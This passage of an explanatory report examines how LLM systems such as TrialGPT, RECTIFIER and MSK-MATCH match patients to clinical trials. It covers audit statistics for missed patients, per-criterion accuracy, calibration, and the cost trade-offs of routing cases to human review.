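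This multiplication is correct only if each percentage describes the patients who passed the previous stage. A hospital that tests each stage separately on the same eligible patients can only work out a range for the total. If the three stages lose entirely different patients, the losses add up to 23% and the system keeps 77%. If the last stage would have lost everyone the first two lost, the system keeps 90%. Patients with thin or scattered records may well be lost at several stages, which would make the total loss smaller but concentrate it on the same kind of patient. Measuring the total loss requires following known eligible patients through the whole system.

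A coordinator cannot tell from the short list how many eligible patients the software missed. If the software in the earlier invented example had missed 40 eligible patients instead of four, the coordinator would still have received the same 50 charts and found the same 16 eligible patients. They can calculate positive predictive value from the list, and it is 32% in both cases, but they cannot calculate sensitivity without knowing how many eligible patients were left off. If a stricter setting cut the list to 20 patients, 12 of them eligible, the coordinator would see far fewer false alarms and might think the software had improved, even though it had missed four more eligible patients.

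The same problem affects published evaluations. Fang and colleagues had clinicians review only the trials that TrialGPT 2.0 had highly recommended, and the clinicians found at least one worth recommending in 91% of cases. Fang and colleagues call this a hit rate and warn against treating it as recall, because nobody reviewed the rest of each list.

### Auditing the excluded cases

A hospital can check for wrongly excluded patients by auditing a random sample of those the software excluded. The auditor should not see the software's reasons, since a plausible one could sway the auditor's judgment. If the software records the stage at which it removed each patient, the hospital can trace each mistaken exclusion in the sample to the filter, the passage search or the LLM's judgment.

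Most audits of a reasonably good system will find few missed patients or none, and it is easy to read too much into finding none. If a share p of the excluded patients are eligible, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the largest share still reasonably compatible with finding none. For large samples this bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

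If an audit of 300 excluded records finds no eligible patients, the 95% upper bound on the proportion who are eligible is about 3/300, or 1%. If the software excluded 10,000 people, anywhere from zero to 100 of them could therefore be eligible. If the short list contained 200 eligible patients, the audit could not rule out that the software had missed a third of all eligible patients, which would be a sensitivity of 67%.

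Auditing 300 charts at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Lowering the upper bound on missed patients from 100 to ten would take close to 3,000 charts and 1,000 hours, which few research teams could spare. The estimate is also imprecise when an audit does find missed patients. If two of the 300 were eligible, the estimate would be about 67 among 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about eight to 240.

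A hospital can learn more from the same hours of chart review by dividing the excluded patients into groups. Suppose a filter on age and diagnosis removed 9,000 of the 10,000 patients, and the LLM removed the other 1,000 after reading their notes. Eligible patients are probably more common among the 1,000. If an auditor reads 300 of those charts and finds nobody eligible, at most about ten people in that group are likely to have been missed. This result doesn't apply to the other 9,000, so the hospital would also need to read a smaller sample of them, or rerun the filter with looser settings and look at who appears. The sample within each group should still be random, because reading only the cases closest to the cut-off would miss patients whom the software excluded wrongly but with high confidence.

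The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every eligible patient. In San Antonio, the human screener found only four of 11. An auditor who missed eligible patients at the same rate could read 300 charts and find none, even if as many as about 270 of the 10,000 patients were eligible. This estimate is based on very few cases, but it is a good reason to give auditors more time than an ordinary screener has, or to have two people read each chart.

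When software searches for trials for a patient, a parallel search by people partly serves as an audit. The University of Illinois tumour board selected 54 trials for 27 patients between February and July 2026. TrialGPT 2.0 found 45 of these, including 37 that the clinical reviewers had missed, and the reviewers found nine that the software had missed. In one case, TrialGPT 2.0 rejected a trial for previously untreated patients because the record mentioned chemotherapy. The reviewers realised that doctors had given it after mistaking the lung tumours for the spread of another cancer, so the lung cancer itself was effectively untreated. An auditor without specialist knowledge might have agreed with the software.

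The software found eight of the 17 suitable trials that the reviewers found, a recall of 47%. This is a fairer test than its 83% recall against the combined list (45 of 54), because most trials are on that list only because the software found them. Comparing the two lists cannot reveal trials that both searches missed. If the searches were independent, there would be about 96 suitable trials in total, some 42 of which neither search found. The searches were probably not independent and the numbers are small, so 42 is only a rough guide.

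Hospitals can also test the software on patients who joined a trial by another route, such as a direct referral from their doctor. If it would have excluded many of them, something is wrong. This test takes much less work than an audit because the hospital already knows that these patients qualified. But it probably makes the software look better than it is, since patients whom doctors notice unaided tend to be the more obvious matches.

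### How long the list should be

Lengthening a list never lowers recall, but each extra entry tends to add less than the one before, because the best candidates usually come first. In the Dutch test of TrialMatchAI, the top five trials included an assigned trial for 44 of the 52 patients, the top ten for 46 and the top 20 for 48. Doctors in TrialGPT's user study took about a minute to screen one patient against one trial without the software's help. At that pace, reading 20 trials instead of five would add about 15 minutes per patient, or 13 hours for all 52, and would find an assigned trial for four more patients.

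A doctor could avoid most of that work by reading beyond the fifth trial only when none of the first five is suitable. That would apply to eight patients and take about two hours. But patients with a suitable trial among the first five might never hear about a better one further down.

The right length also depends on what the list is for. Ruth may need only one good trial, so her oncologist might be content with a high hit rate. But a trial that needs participants isn't helped if her list contains only other trials. In Fang and colleagues' test with 126 synthetic patients, 95% had at least one trial that clinicians would recommend in their top ten, but only 70% had the intended trial there. A short list can also leave out most of a patient's options. In the TREC 2022 benchmark, patients were eligible for 79 trials on average, and a list of 20 could show a patient with that many options at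 most about a quarter of them.

Lists that pass from one program to another can be much longer than lists for people. In *Recommending Clinical Trials for Online Patient Cases using Artificial Intelligence*, TrialGPT's search sends 1,000 trials to the LLM, which compares each with the patient before the system selects the top ten. Keeping many trials until the final step takes more computing but adds no reading time for people. The strictest cut also comes after the LLM has read the criteria, when there is more evidence for the decision.

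When a coordinator searches for patients, every extra name means another chart to read. Suppose, in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a looser setting flagged 120 people instead of 50 and found 19 of the 20 eligible patients instead of 16. The coordinator would read 70 more charts, which takes about 23 hours, or nearly eight hours for each additional eligible patient. Reading the 950 unflagged charts in random order would take about 79 hours per eligible patient. A team with few places left might reasonably keep the shorter list, but the patients it overlooks will tend to be those whose records contain the least information.

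## Judging each criterion and showing the evidence

Once a search has produced a short list of patients, the software compares each one with the protocol in detail. Many LLM systems use criterion-level judgment, in which the model judges a patient against one criterion at a time and the software combines the answers into a verdict or score. A coordinator who doubts the verdict can then look for the answer that caused it.

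Errors are hard to trace without a separate answer for each criterion. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, each of the six invented protocols had only five criteria. ChatGPT still missed all four patients who qualified for the two trials of treatment before surgery, and it wrongly accepted 19 patients for one and 15 for the other. The study scored only the final verdicts, so its results don't show which criteria ChatGPT misjudged.

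### Splitting the protocol into questions

*Scaling Clinical Trial Matching Using Large Language Models* (2023) sets out the logic that connects the inclusion criteria (I) and the exclusion criteria (E):

eligible = I₁ and I₂ and … and not E₁ and not E₂ and …

*Computational Framework for Structuring and Analyzing Clinical Trial Criteria* reports that most criteria in the three trials it examined were yes-or-no questions with one answer per patient, but several in each trial needed many separate facts or depended on intermediate results. It also reports that hospitals' internal protocol documents often contain definitions and conditions that the summaries on ClinicalTrials.gov leave out. A system that reads only the registry may therefore judge Ruth against an incomplete set of rules.

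One trial can also recruit several groups with different requirements. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the LLM first pick out the groups relevant to the patient and then judge her eligibility for each, so that a rule meant for one group doesn't exclude her from another.

Developers also have to decide how many questions to ask the model at once. TrialGPT sends two requests for each patient and trial, one with all the inclusion criteria and one with all the exclusion criteria. RECTIFIER, the heart failure system, asks each question separately. Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*, tried combining RECTIFIER's questions. This cut the cost from ten cents per patient to two, but specificity fell from 93.9% to 77.9% and sensitivity from 92.3% to 73.7%, which means a hospital would miss about one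 eligible patient in four instead of one in 13.

### One criterion, step by step

Suppose Ruth's trial excludes anyone who had radiotherapy in the 28 days before the first dose of the trial drug. It makes an exception for palliative radiotherapy to bone (given to relieve symptoms) that ended at least 14 days before that dose. Ruth would take her first dose on 30 June.

The software first splits the criterion into its parts. The criterion excludes Ruth if she had radiotherapy in the 28 days, unless the treatment was palliative, was to bone, and ended at least 14 days before the first dose.

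Next, the software looks for passages about radiotherapy. RECTIFIER does this by splitting a patient's notes into chunks of up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and giving the model the three chunks closest in meaning to the question. In Ruth's chart, the search might return a March note saying she has never had radiotherapy and a 12 June letter saying she completed palliative radiotherapy to a bone metastasis in her left hip on 10 June. The March note was correct at the time, but the model has to recognise that the letter supersedes it.

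The model then applies the rule. From 10 June to 30 June is 20 days, which is within the 28-day window. But the treatment was palliative, targeted bone, and ended more than 14 days before the first dose. The exception applies, so the criterion does not exclude her.

TrialGPT's model reports such an answer as a short explanation, followed by the numbers of the relevant sentences in the patient's note and then a label. For an exclusion criterion, the label is "excluded", "not excluded", "not enough information" or "not applicable". Ruth's label for radiotherapy is "not excluded". For an inclusion criterion, the first two labels become "included" and "not included". *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* explains that protocols word exclusions inconsistently. "Pregnancy" and "The patient should not be pregnant" can both appear under the exclusion heading to exclude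 pregnant patients, but a model that only checked whether each statement was true of the patient would give opposite answers.

Small changes in the chart or the schedule can change the label. If the letter didn't give the reason for Ruth's radiotherapy, the correct label would be "not enough information". If it gave the end of treatment only as "earlier this month", the end date would be between 1 and 12 June, or 18 to 29 days before the first dose. She would then either qualify for the exception or fall outside the window, so "not excluded" would still be correct. But if the team moved her first dose forward to 22 June, the gap would be only 12 days and the criterion would exclude her. The software should therefore store the assumed date of the first dose with the label.

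### Combining the labels

TrialGPT turns the labels for one patient and one trial into a score:

score = share of inclusion criteria met − 1 if she fails any inclusion criterion − 1 if any exclusion criterion applies + relevance/100 + eligibility/100

The share excludes criteria labelled "not applicable". The LLM provides the last two numbers after reading the criterion-level answers: a relevance score from 0 to 100, and an eligibility score from minus the relevance score to plus the relevance score. The highest possible total is 3.

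Suppose Ruth's trial has eight inclusion criteria. She meets six, one lacks information and one doesn't apply, so her share is 6/7, or 0.86. No exclusion applies, and the LLM gives her 90 for relevance and 70 for eligibility. Her score is 0.86 + 0.90 + 0.70 = 2.46. If the LLM overlooked the exception for palliative radiotherapy, she would lose a full point and score 1.46, or less if it also lowered her eligibility rating. Syed and colleagues counted a score of 2 or more as a match in San Antonio, so Ruth would no longer count as a match there because of this mistake.

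TrialGPT's combined score separated eligible from ineligible trials only moderately well. With GPT-4, it reached 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The LLM's eligibility rating alone reached 0.79, and the share of inclusion criteria met alone reached 0.68, so the simple counts added little to the rating.

A simple rule can replace the score. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compared four ways of turning TrialGPT's labels into a yes or no. One required the patient to meet every inclusion criterion, another followed the majority of criteria, and a third used TrialGPT's score with a cut-off learned from data. The fourth accepted the patient unless the model labelled an inclusion criterion "not included" or an exclusion criterion "excluded", and it worked best on the development data. Under this rule, a gap in the record never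 disqualifies a patient, which suits prescreening because a coordinator can still fill the gap.

### How accurate the answers are

The best-known accuracy figure for judging single criteria is TrialGPT's 87.3%, published in 2024. Three physicians checked GPT-4's answers on 1,015 patient-criterion pairs. The reference label for each pair was the one that at least two of them had chosen, or one they agreed on after discussion. Individual physicians scored 88.7% to 90.0% against the same labels.

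That comparison is biased in favor of both the physicians and the model. Each physician helped set the standard that the study used to score them. The physicians also rated the model's explanation before giving their own label, which may have shifted the standard towards the model's answers. The patients' notes averaged only 89 words, so the result is weak evidence of performance on a chart with years of entries.

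Unlu and colleagues used real charts, with an average of 120 notes from the previous two years. The heart failure trial had 23 criteria. Structured data was enough to assess ten, and RECTIFIER and the study staff each answered the other 13 from the notes. An expert clinician's blinded review of the charts was the reference standard. Accuracy on individual criteria ranged from 97.9% to 100% for RECTIFIER and from 91.7% to 100% for the staff. The only clear difference was on whether the patient had symptomatic heart failure, where RECTIFIER scored 97.9% and the staff 91.7%.

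Most of the other criteria were exclusions that hardly any patients met, so high accuracy was easy to achieve. Only one of 1,418 patients was pregnant or breastfeeding, so a program that always answered "no" would have been 99.9% accurate. For severe aortic valve disease, which 25 of 1,482 patients had, the same program would have scored 98.3%, not far below RECTIFIER's 99.4%.

The results for overall eligibility are more informative. Among 1,509 patients, 1,162 of whom were eligible, RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.9%, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for the staff. RECTIFIER missed about 89 eligible patients and accepted about 21 ineligible ones, while the staff missed about 115 and accepted about 57. This is good evidence for one trial in one hospital system, although the reference standard depended on a single clinician.

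The researchers also had links to industry. Mass General Brigham's *AI screens heart failure patients for clinical trial eligibility* states that Microsoft gave them free access to the model but took no part in the analysis. When the team published a later trial, three members reported that they had recently acquired shares in AIwithCare, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI screening for clinical trial speeds up enrollment*.

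*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026) compared three models at a French cancer centre. The study, PANCR-AI, covered 341 patient-trial pairs from 85 patients and 12 trials. Two oncologists independently judged each pair from the patient's tumour board report, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4.5 missed 29 of the 180 eligible pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 30 and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, missed 14. Each model wrongly accepted 12 or 13 of the 161 ineligible pairs. The paper's table seems to swap the headings for missed and wrongly accepted pairs, but the counts given here match its stated sensitivities of 83.9%, 83.3% and 92.2%. Claessens and colleagues suggest that Mistral's French training data may explain its lead.

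The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on longer criteria. A longer criterion usually contains more conditions and exceptions, like the one about Ruth's radiotherapy. Splitting it before asking the model might help, though PANCR-AI didn't test this. The study dropped criteria that could not be judged from the reports, such as life expectancy and contraception. For one trial, it used only 31% of the inclusion criteria. Its results therefore show only possible eligibility, and a coordinator would still have to check the dropped criteria.

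Newer evidence on single criteria from real charts is scarce. Syed and colleagues scored whole patients rather than each criterion. *TrialJev* comes with a warning not to use the model for clinical decisions or enrolment.

### Why small errors add up

If a model judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of judging all 20 of a trial's criteria correctly for one patient. TrialGPT's 1,015 answers came from 105 patient-trial pairs, or nearly ten criteria per pair. With 87.3% accuracy per criterion, and again assuming independent errors, it would get every criterion right for about 27% of pairs.

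Final verdicts are often better than this, mainly because many wrong labels don't change the verdict. On exclusion criteria, TrialGPT tended to confuse "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable". None of these labels disqualifies a patient under the permissive rule, so mixing them up only lowers accuracy on the criterion. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult charts, so more of the other charts have none. And an ineligible patient often fails several criteria, any one of which is enough to exclude her.

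The last of these effects improves verdicts on ineligible patients far more than on eligible ones. Suppose that every error on the 20 criteria reverses a pass or a fail. The model accepts a patient who fails exactly one criterion only if it gets that one wrong and the other 19 right, and the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 2%. It therefore rejects 98% of such patients, but it accepts only 36% of eligible ones. If 5% of all patients are eligible, about 95% of its verdicts are correct even though it misses nearly two-thirds of the eligible patients.

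The model loses fewer eligible patients when fewer of its errors disqualify them. If only a third of its errors on eligible patients produced a disqualifying label, it would accept about 71% of those patients. A similar gap appears in published results. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a meta-analysis of machine-learning tools that includes older methods, reports a pooled accuracy of 93% for identifying eligibility criteria but a sensitivity of 80%.

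Accuracy on a patient's overall eligibility can be lower than the product of the accuracies on each criterion. RECTIFIER's accuracies on 13 criteria multiply to 95.5%, but its accuracy on overall eligibility was 92.7%. The comparison is loose because the number of patients scored varied from 317 to 1,654 by criterion. Hospitals still need to measure the accuracy of the final verdict directly.

### Where the errors come from

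If a chart omits something, such as radiotherapy at another hospital, a model can conclude that it never happened. RECTIFIER could answer only "yes" or "no", so it could not report such a gap. This matters little for dialysis, which a heart patient's notes would almost certainly mention, but it matters more for a short course of treatment elsewhere. In PANCR-AI, both the oncologists and the models had to count missing information in the patient's favour, so the results don't show whether the models could recognise a gap. TrialGPT sometimes made the opposite mistake. Of the 26 answers that the physicians judged incorrect, eight were requests for more information when the note already implied the answer.

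Negation causes errors in reading both the chart and the protocol. A search for brain metastases, for example, may match the sentence "no sign of spread to the brain". Most of TrialGPT's incorrect explanations were for criteria labelled "not included" or "not excluded", which usually require the model to infer something the note doesn't state. Telling a patient's own history of cancer from a relative's seems easier, since it was not a major cause of failure in PANCR-AI.

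Models also make mistakes about timing. The three models in PANCR-AI did poorly at judging which past events still mattered and at recognising recent conditions that had resolved. In early tests of RECTIFIER with smaller chunks of text, the model concluded that a patient was still taking a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs because the search had missed the passage about stopping it. Copied notes probably make this worse. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) cites a study that found a median redundancy of 59% in outpatient notes. A statement that Ruth has never had radiotherapy could be copied into newer notes long after she has had it.

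Similar diagnoses led to two of the three false matches in San Antonio, both in patients with Lewy body disease. Four of TrialGPT's 26 incorrect answers also came from a lack of medical knowledge, such as not knowing that two terms meant the same thing. A larger or more specialised model might avoid some of these errors, but it would not supply a fact missing from the chart.

Syed and colleagues partly blame inconsistently worded criteria for their system's false matches and call for standard language in protocols. That would help with phrases like "recent cardiac event", which two careful doctors could read differently, but the confusion over Lewy body disease looks more like a gap in the model's knowledge. Developers can also add ambiguity through the labels they choose. Seven of TrialGPT's 26 incorrect answers came from overlap between "not enough information" and "not applicable".

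Scanned documents may not reach the model in readable form. Claessens and colleagues could not use some poor-quality scans, and they excluded 46 of 141 patients because their tumour board reports lacked the necessary data. Accuracy figures don't include such patients, but a hospital that relies on the software still has to screen them.

### Free reasoning or explicit rules

The model can read the criterion and the passages and decide whether the patient meets it, as in TrialGPT and RECTIFIER, or it can extract the facts and leave the decision to ordinary code. For Ruth, the model would record the end date (10 June), the site (bone) and the purpose (palliative), and the code would count the days and apply the exception. If the date of her first dose changed, the code could recalculate the answer without the model rereading the chart. A coordinator could also correct a wrong date without working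 through a paragraph of reasoning.

Explicit rules have performed well when people put enough work into them. The two leading systems in a 2018 competition used hand-built rules and patterns and scored 0.91 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They relied on manual analysis of 202 patient records, which few hospitals could repeat for every new trial. *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching* reports 87% accuracy for GPT-4 without any training examples, though experts had written guidance for it. The two results use different measures, so they do not show which approach was better.

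LLMs can now do much of the translation into rules. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM converts both the criteria and the patient's record into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 checks whether they are compatible. The paper acknowledges that purely rule-based systems handle incomplete records poorly, so its LLM also infers likely missing facts. This makes the system more flexible, but Z3 checks only the logic, not whether the inferred facts are true. *PRomop* (2026) describes EXACT, a matching program that compares each criterion with a structured version of the record and labels each trial "eligible", "potential" or "ineligible".

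Criteria that depend on clinical judgment are hard to express in formal terms. Zhou and colleagues therefore use logical conditions for the search but have an LLM judge the final match from the original text. LLMs can be consistent even without formal conditions. When Unlu and colleagues ran RECTIFIER five times on the same patients, its answers were at least 99% consistent on every criterion, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

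It is sensible to use code for dates, ages and laboratory limits, and a model for criteria such as whether a patient's breathlessness comes from heart failure. Showing that this works better than either method alone would require comparing them on the same hospital records. Developers also have a stake in such comparisons. *Scaling Clinical Trial Matching Using Large Language Models* used a baseline expert system that some of its own researchers had built and that a large health network was testing at the time.

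### Explanations and quotations

Leach and colleagues argue that a clinician can follow their model's written reasoning and find where it misread the case. Unlu and colleagues are more doubtful. They describe an older woman with obesity who had breathlessness, swollen legs and raised pressures in the heart. The study staff followed her doctor's note, which ruled out heart failure because a blood test was normal, but that test is less reliable in people with obesity. RECTIFIER, which uses GPT-4, correctly answered that she had heart failure, yet the researchers say nobody can determine how GPT-4 reached that answer.

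Asking the model to explain itself would not have settled the question, because an LLM writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting likely words one after another, and does not record the computation behind its answer. TrialGPT's model writes its explanation before the label, so the explanation can influence the label. But the model may still favour a label for other reasons, such as a common pattern in its training data, and write an explanation that fits.

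*Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* calls TrialGPT's explanations faithful, but the physicians rated only whether they were correct, and 87.8% were. An explanation can be correct without being the reason for the answer. One way to check is to delete the passage the explanation relies on and run the model again. If the model still labelled Ruth "not excluded" after someone removed the word "palliative" from her letter, its answer probably did not depend on the exception.

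A coordinator doesn't need to know what happened inside the model if the facts in its explanation are in the chart and the reasoning is sound. But a fluent explanation can seem convincing before anyone has checked it. A quotation is easier to check, because a person can find it in the record and read the text around it, and a simple program can confirm that the words appear there. Because TrialGPT cites sentences by number, the software can copy each sentence directly from the note. The model can still choose the wrong sentence, but it cannot alter the wording.

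A genuine quotation can still mislead if a later note contradicts it. In the physicians' review, 90.1% of the sentences TrialGPT cited were relevant, but it missed about one in eight of the sentences it should have cited. The physicians found a relevant sentence for only 405 of the 1,015 combinations of patient and criterion. For the other 60%, there was nothing to quote, so the software could show a coordinator only which documents it searched and what dates they cover.

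## Deciding which cases a person must review

A coordinator who checked every answer on every criterion would save little time, so some designs let the software settle part of the work alone. Routing is the rule for which cases the software settles and which go to a person. In Ruth's case, the software might settle the criteria on age and diagnosis and send the coordinator only the question about radiotherapy. It might also settle a patient's overall eligibility, for example by removing someone from the list before anyone opens the chart.

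### What a threshold trades

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without human review. A hospital also needs to know the error rate among those cases. The error rate usually rises with coverage, because a system that decides more cases has to decide harder ones.

Suppose a system gives a verdict on each of 1,000 patients, with a confidence for each verdict, and 64 verdicts are wrong. Three of the errors are among the 500 verdicts with a confidence of 99% or more, six are among the 200 from 95% to 99%, 25 are among the 200 from 80% to 95%, and 30 are among the 100 below 80%. People review every verdict with a confidence below a set threshold, and each chart takes them 20 minutes.

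| System settles verdicts with confidence of | Coverage | Errors among settled cases | Error rate among settled cases | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 50% | 3 | 0.6% | 167 |
| 95% or more | 70% | 9 | 1.3% | 100 |
| 80% or more | 90% | 34 | 3.8% | 33 |
| Any level | 100% | 64 | 6.4% | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% saves 67 hours and lets through six more errors, or about 11 hours saved per extra error. Lowering it again to 80% saves another 67 hours but lets through 25 more errors, or less than three hours saved per extra error. One in eight of the verdicts newly settled at 80% is wrong, although the overall error rate is only 3.8%. A hospital choosing a threshold should therefore check the error rate among the verdicts that each lower threshold adds, as well as the overall rate.

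When few patients are eligible, a model can also miss many of them and still have a low overall error rate, so hospitals need separate error rates for "eligible" and "ineligible" verdicts.

*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) evaluates a model that reads images of breast tissue instead of text. In a prospective test at three centres, the model looked for cancer before surgery and excluded 76.9% of cases from routine review as confident negatives. Its negative predictive value, the share of its negative results that were correct, was 95.3%, so about one in 21 excluded cases was malignant. The paper calls these exclusions safe, but a hospital might reasonably want a stricter threshold for cancer.

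### When a review is worth its cost

A person should review a case if leaving it to the system would cost more, on average, than the review:

probability of error × cost of that error > cost of review

Review is worthwhile when the probability of error is above a threshold, which is the cost of review divided by the cost of the error.

Staff hours are a convenient common unit, and a 20-minute review takes 0.33 hours. If the software wrongly marks a patient as eligible, staff may spend time on tests and appointments before someone notices. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity in Phase I Oncology* (Kern, 2026) cites up to 8.5 hours of staff time and $25,000 for each patient who fails formal screening. If we count only the 8.5 hours, the threshold is 0.33/8.5, or about 3.9%.

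If the software wrongly marks a patient as ineligible, the patient loses an option and the trial loses a participant. Timesheets don't record these losses, so the hospital has to decide how many hours of a coordinator's time it would spend to find one more eligible patient. The threshold is 0.33/40, or about 0.8%, if it would spend 40 hours, and 6.7% if it would spend only five.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 34 of the 50 flagged patients were ineligible. This 68% probability of error is far above 3.9%, so a coordinator should review every flagged chart. Among the 950 unflagged patients, four (0.4%) were eligible. This is below 0.8%, so reading all 950 charts would not be worthwhile even for a hospital that values each find at 40 hours. But if three of the four were among 150 patients with thin records, the probability of error in that group would be 2%, and those 150 charts would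 be worth reading for that hospital.

A mistake matters more at enrolment, where a wrong inclusion could expose someone to a dangerous drug. If a hospital treated that harm as equal to 1,000 hours of work, it would review any patient with more than a 0.03% chance of being ineligible. Few systems could be shown to have an error rate that low, so in practice the rule means that a physician reviews every patient who is about to enrol.

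The calculation assumes the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half of them, each review is half as valuable and the threshold doubles.

Some teams apply the same reasoning without a formula. In *Improving Identification and Enrollment in HR+/HER2− Breast Cancer Trials Using AI*, Liu, Gong and colleagues relaxed their software's criteria to reduce missed patients, then had experts check the longer list. A team without enough hours for every worthwhile review can rank the cases and start with those where an hour of checking prevents the most expected harm. *Impact of Large Language Models on Trial-to-Patient Matching Efficiency* describes a simpler approach, in which Tempus uses a match score to decide which patients staff should look at first. Starting with the most likely matches helps to fill a trial quickly, but patients whom the software has underrated wait longest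 and may never get a review.

### Confidence and calibration

The decision rule requires a probability of error, which can be taken from the model's own confidence only if the model is well calibrated. This means that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

A hospital can test calibration by grouping past verdicts by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. Suppose only 95% of the verdicts with 99% confidence are correct. The real probability of error is then 5%, five times the 1% implied by the model's confidence. With the 3.9% threshold, a person should review the "eligible" verdicts in that group, but the software would accept them without review.

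An LLM's stated confidence is a weak guide to which cases need review. When a model writes "95% confident", the number is not based on how often it has been wrong in the past. Software can instead read the probabilities that the model computes for each possible label, but these measure how likely the label is as the next piece of text, and a wrong label can have a high probability.

A model's confidence also depends on the records it is given. If the search misses the letter about Ruth's radiotherapy and returns only the March note, which records that she has never had any, a confident answer that she has had none would fit the retrieved evidence but would be wrong.

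A patient's overall eligibility can be much less certain than any single criterion, because small errors add up. If a model is 99% accurate on each of 20 criteria and its errors are independent, it has only an 82% chance of getting all of them right.

Calibration can fail when a hospital moves a system to a new trial. In the example with 50 flagged patients, 2% of all patients were eligible and 68% of the flags were wrong. If 20% had been eligible, only 15% of the same software's flags would have been wrong. Changing the model can have a similar effect. *Evaluation of large language models for automated clinical trial matching in oncology* found that models differed in their confidence when the data were uncertain, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

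Hospitals can use their own error counts instead of the model's confidence. They need a set of cases with a reliable reference standard, preferably from the same kind of trial, and the set must be large if the threshold is low. To show that the error rate in a group is probably below 0.8%, a hospital would need about 375 checked cases in that group with no errors.

### Routing without a confidence score

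Many systems send a case to a person when the model answers "not enough information". That catches gaps in the record that the model detects, but it would probably miss most misreadings, because misreading a date, for example, doesn't leave a gap to detect. AJMC (2025), a health care news outlet, describes a review of 42 screening errors, half by GPT-3.5 and half by GPT-4. In 95% of GPT-4's errors and 71% of GPT-3.5's, the model had found the right text but misinterpreted details such as dates or clinical requirements. Both models are old, and newer ones may misread less.

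Disagreement between several models, or between several runs of one model, may also signal that a person should review a case. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes this design for a related task, choosing which registered trials belong in a literature review. Several LLM agents, each with a different assigned persona, label every trial "yes", "no" or "maybe". If they disagree, another agent asks them follow-up questions and they try again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The system settles a trial when the agents agree on "yes" or "no". A person reviews the trials that the agents agree are "maybe" or still disagree about, along with any that a separate web search finds.

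How well disagreement between agents identifies cases for human review depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, they all agree on 73% of questions, and only about 0.14% of those agreed answers are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question and are wrong on 10%. Agents built on the same model and reading the same passages are probably somewhere in between. Extra rounds of questions could also make the agents agree without making their answers more accurate. That would raise coverage and hide disagreement that should have sent the case to a person.

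A hospital can also choose what a person reviews by the type of criterion, regardless of the model's confidence. For example, a person could check every exclusion criterion that protects patients from harm, such as a recent heart problem, while the software checks age limits without review. This takes more staff time than reviewing only the low-confidence answers on those safety criteria, but it does not rely on the model's confidence being lower when it is wrong.

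### MSK-MATCH

Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues tested MSK-MATCH, a system that settles most cases automatically, at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York (*AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, 2025). The system combines an LLM with retrieval and a curated knowledge base on cancer trials, and it supports each prediction with an explanation based on the source text. The retrospective test covered 731 patients, six breast cancer trials and 88,518 documents.

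MSK-MATCH settled 61.9% of cases and sent the other 38.1% to people. The combined workflow had 98.6% accuracy, 98.4% sensitivity and 98.7% specificity, which matched or exceeded the results of people alone and the AI alone. Filling in the screening form with the model's explanations shortened each human review from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. Comparing one patient with one trial cost $0.96 on average.

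The 98.6% accuracy is for the whole workflow, but a hospital considering automatic decisions needs to know the accuracy of those decisions alone. If the percentages all refer to the same cases, then out of every 1,000 cases the system decided 619, people reviewed 381, and about 14 were wrong. If all 14 errors were among the 619, the system's error rate on its own was 2.3%. If all 14 were among the 381, the system made no errors on its own and the reviewed cases had an error rate of 3.7%. The overall figure is consistent with both possibilities, but the first would call for a stricter routing rule and the second for better human review.

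The time savings come from both routing and faster review. The table applies the reported percentages and times to 1,000 cases. It assumes that the cases MSK-MATCH decided without human review would have taken as long to review as the others.

| Arrangement | Cases a person reviews | Time per review | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review of every case | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 333 hours |
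| Routing, with ordinary manual review | 381 | 20 minutes | 127 hours |
| Routing, with the model's explanations | 381 | 43 seconds | 4.6 hours |
| Review of every case, with the model's explanations | 1,000 | 43 seconds | 11.9 hours |

When a review takes 43 seconds, letting the system settle 619 of every 1,000 cases alone saves only about seven hours. A hospital could have a person review every case and still cut its review time by 96%. If a missed patient is valued at 40 hours, the 43-second review lowers the threshold for reviewing an "ineligible" verdict from 0.8% to about 0.03%, so nearly every case would qualify for review under the decision rule.

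That argument depends on a 43-second review catching as many errors as a 20-minute one. Nobody can read 121 documents in 43 seconds, so the reviewer must rely on the evidence the model chose. The two times are also comparable only if similar reviewers handled equally difficult cases both ways and the timing included any searching in the record. The team planned to begin a prospective study in January 2026. A research coordinator would verify the predictions and resolve ambiguities through a web interface, and clinicians would alternate each month between this workflow and usual care.

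### The adapted TrialGPT in San Antonio

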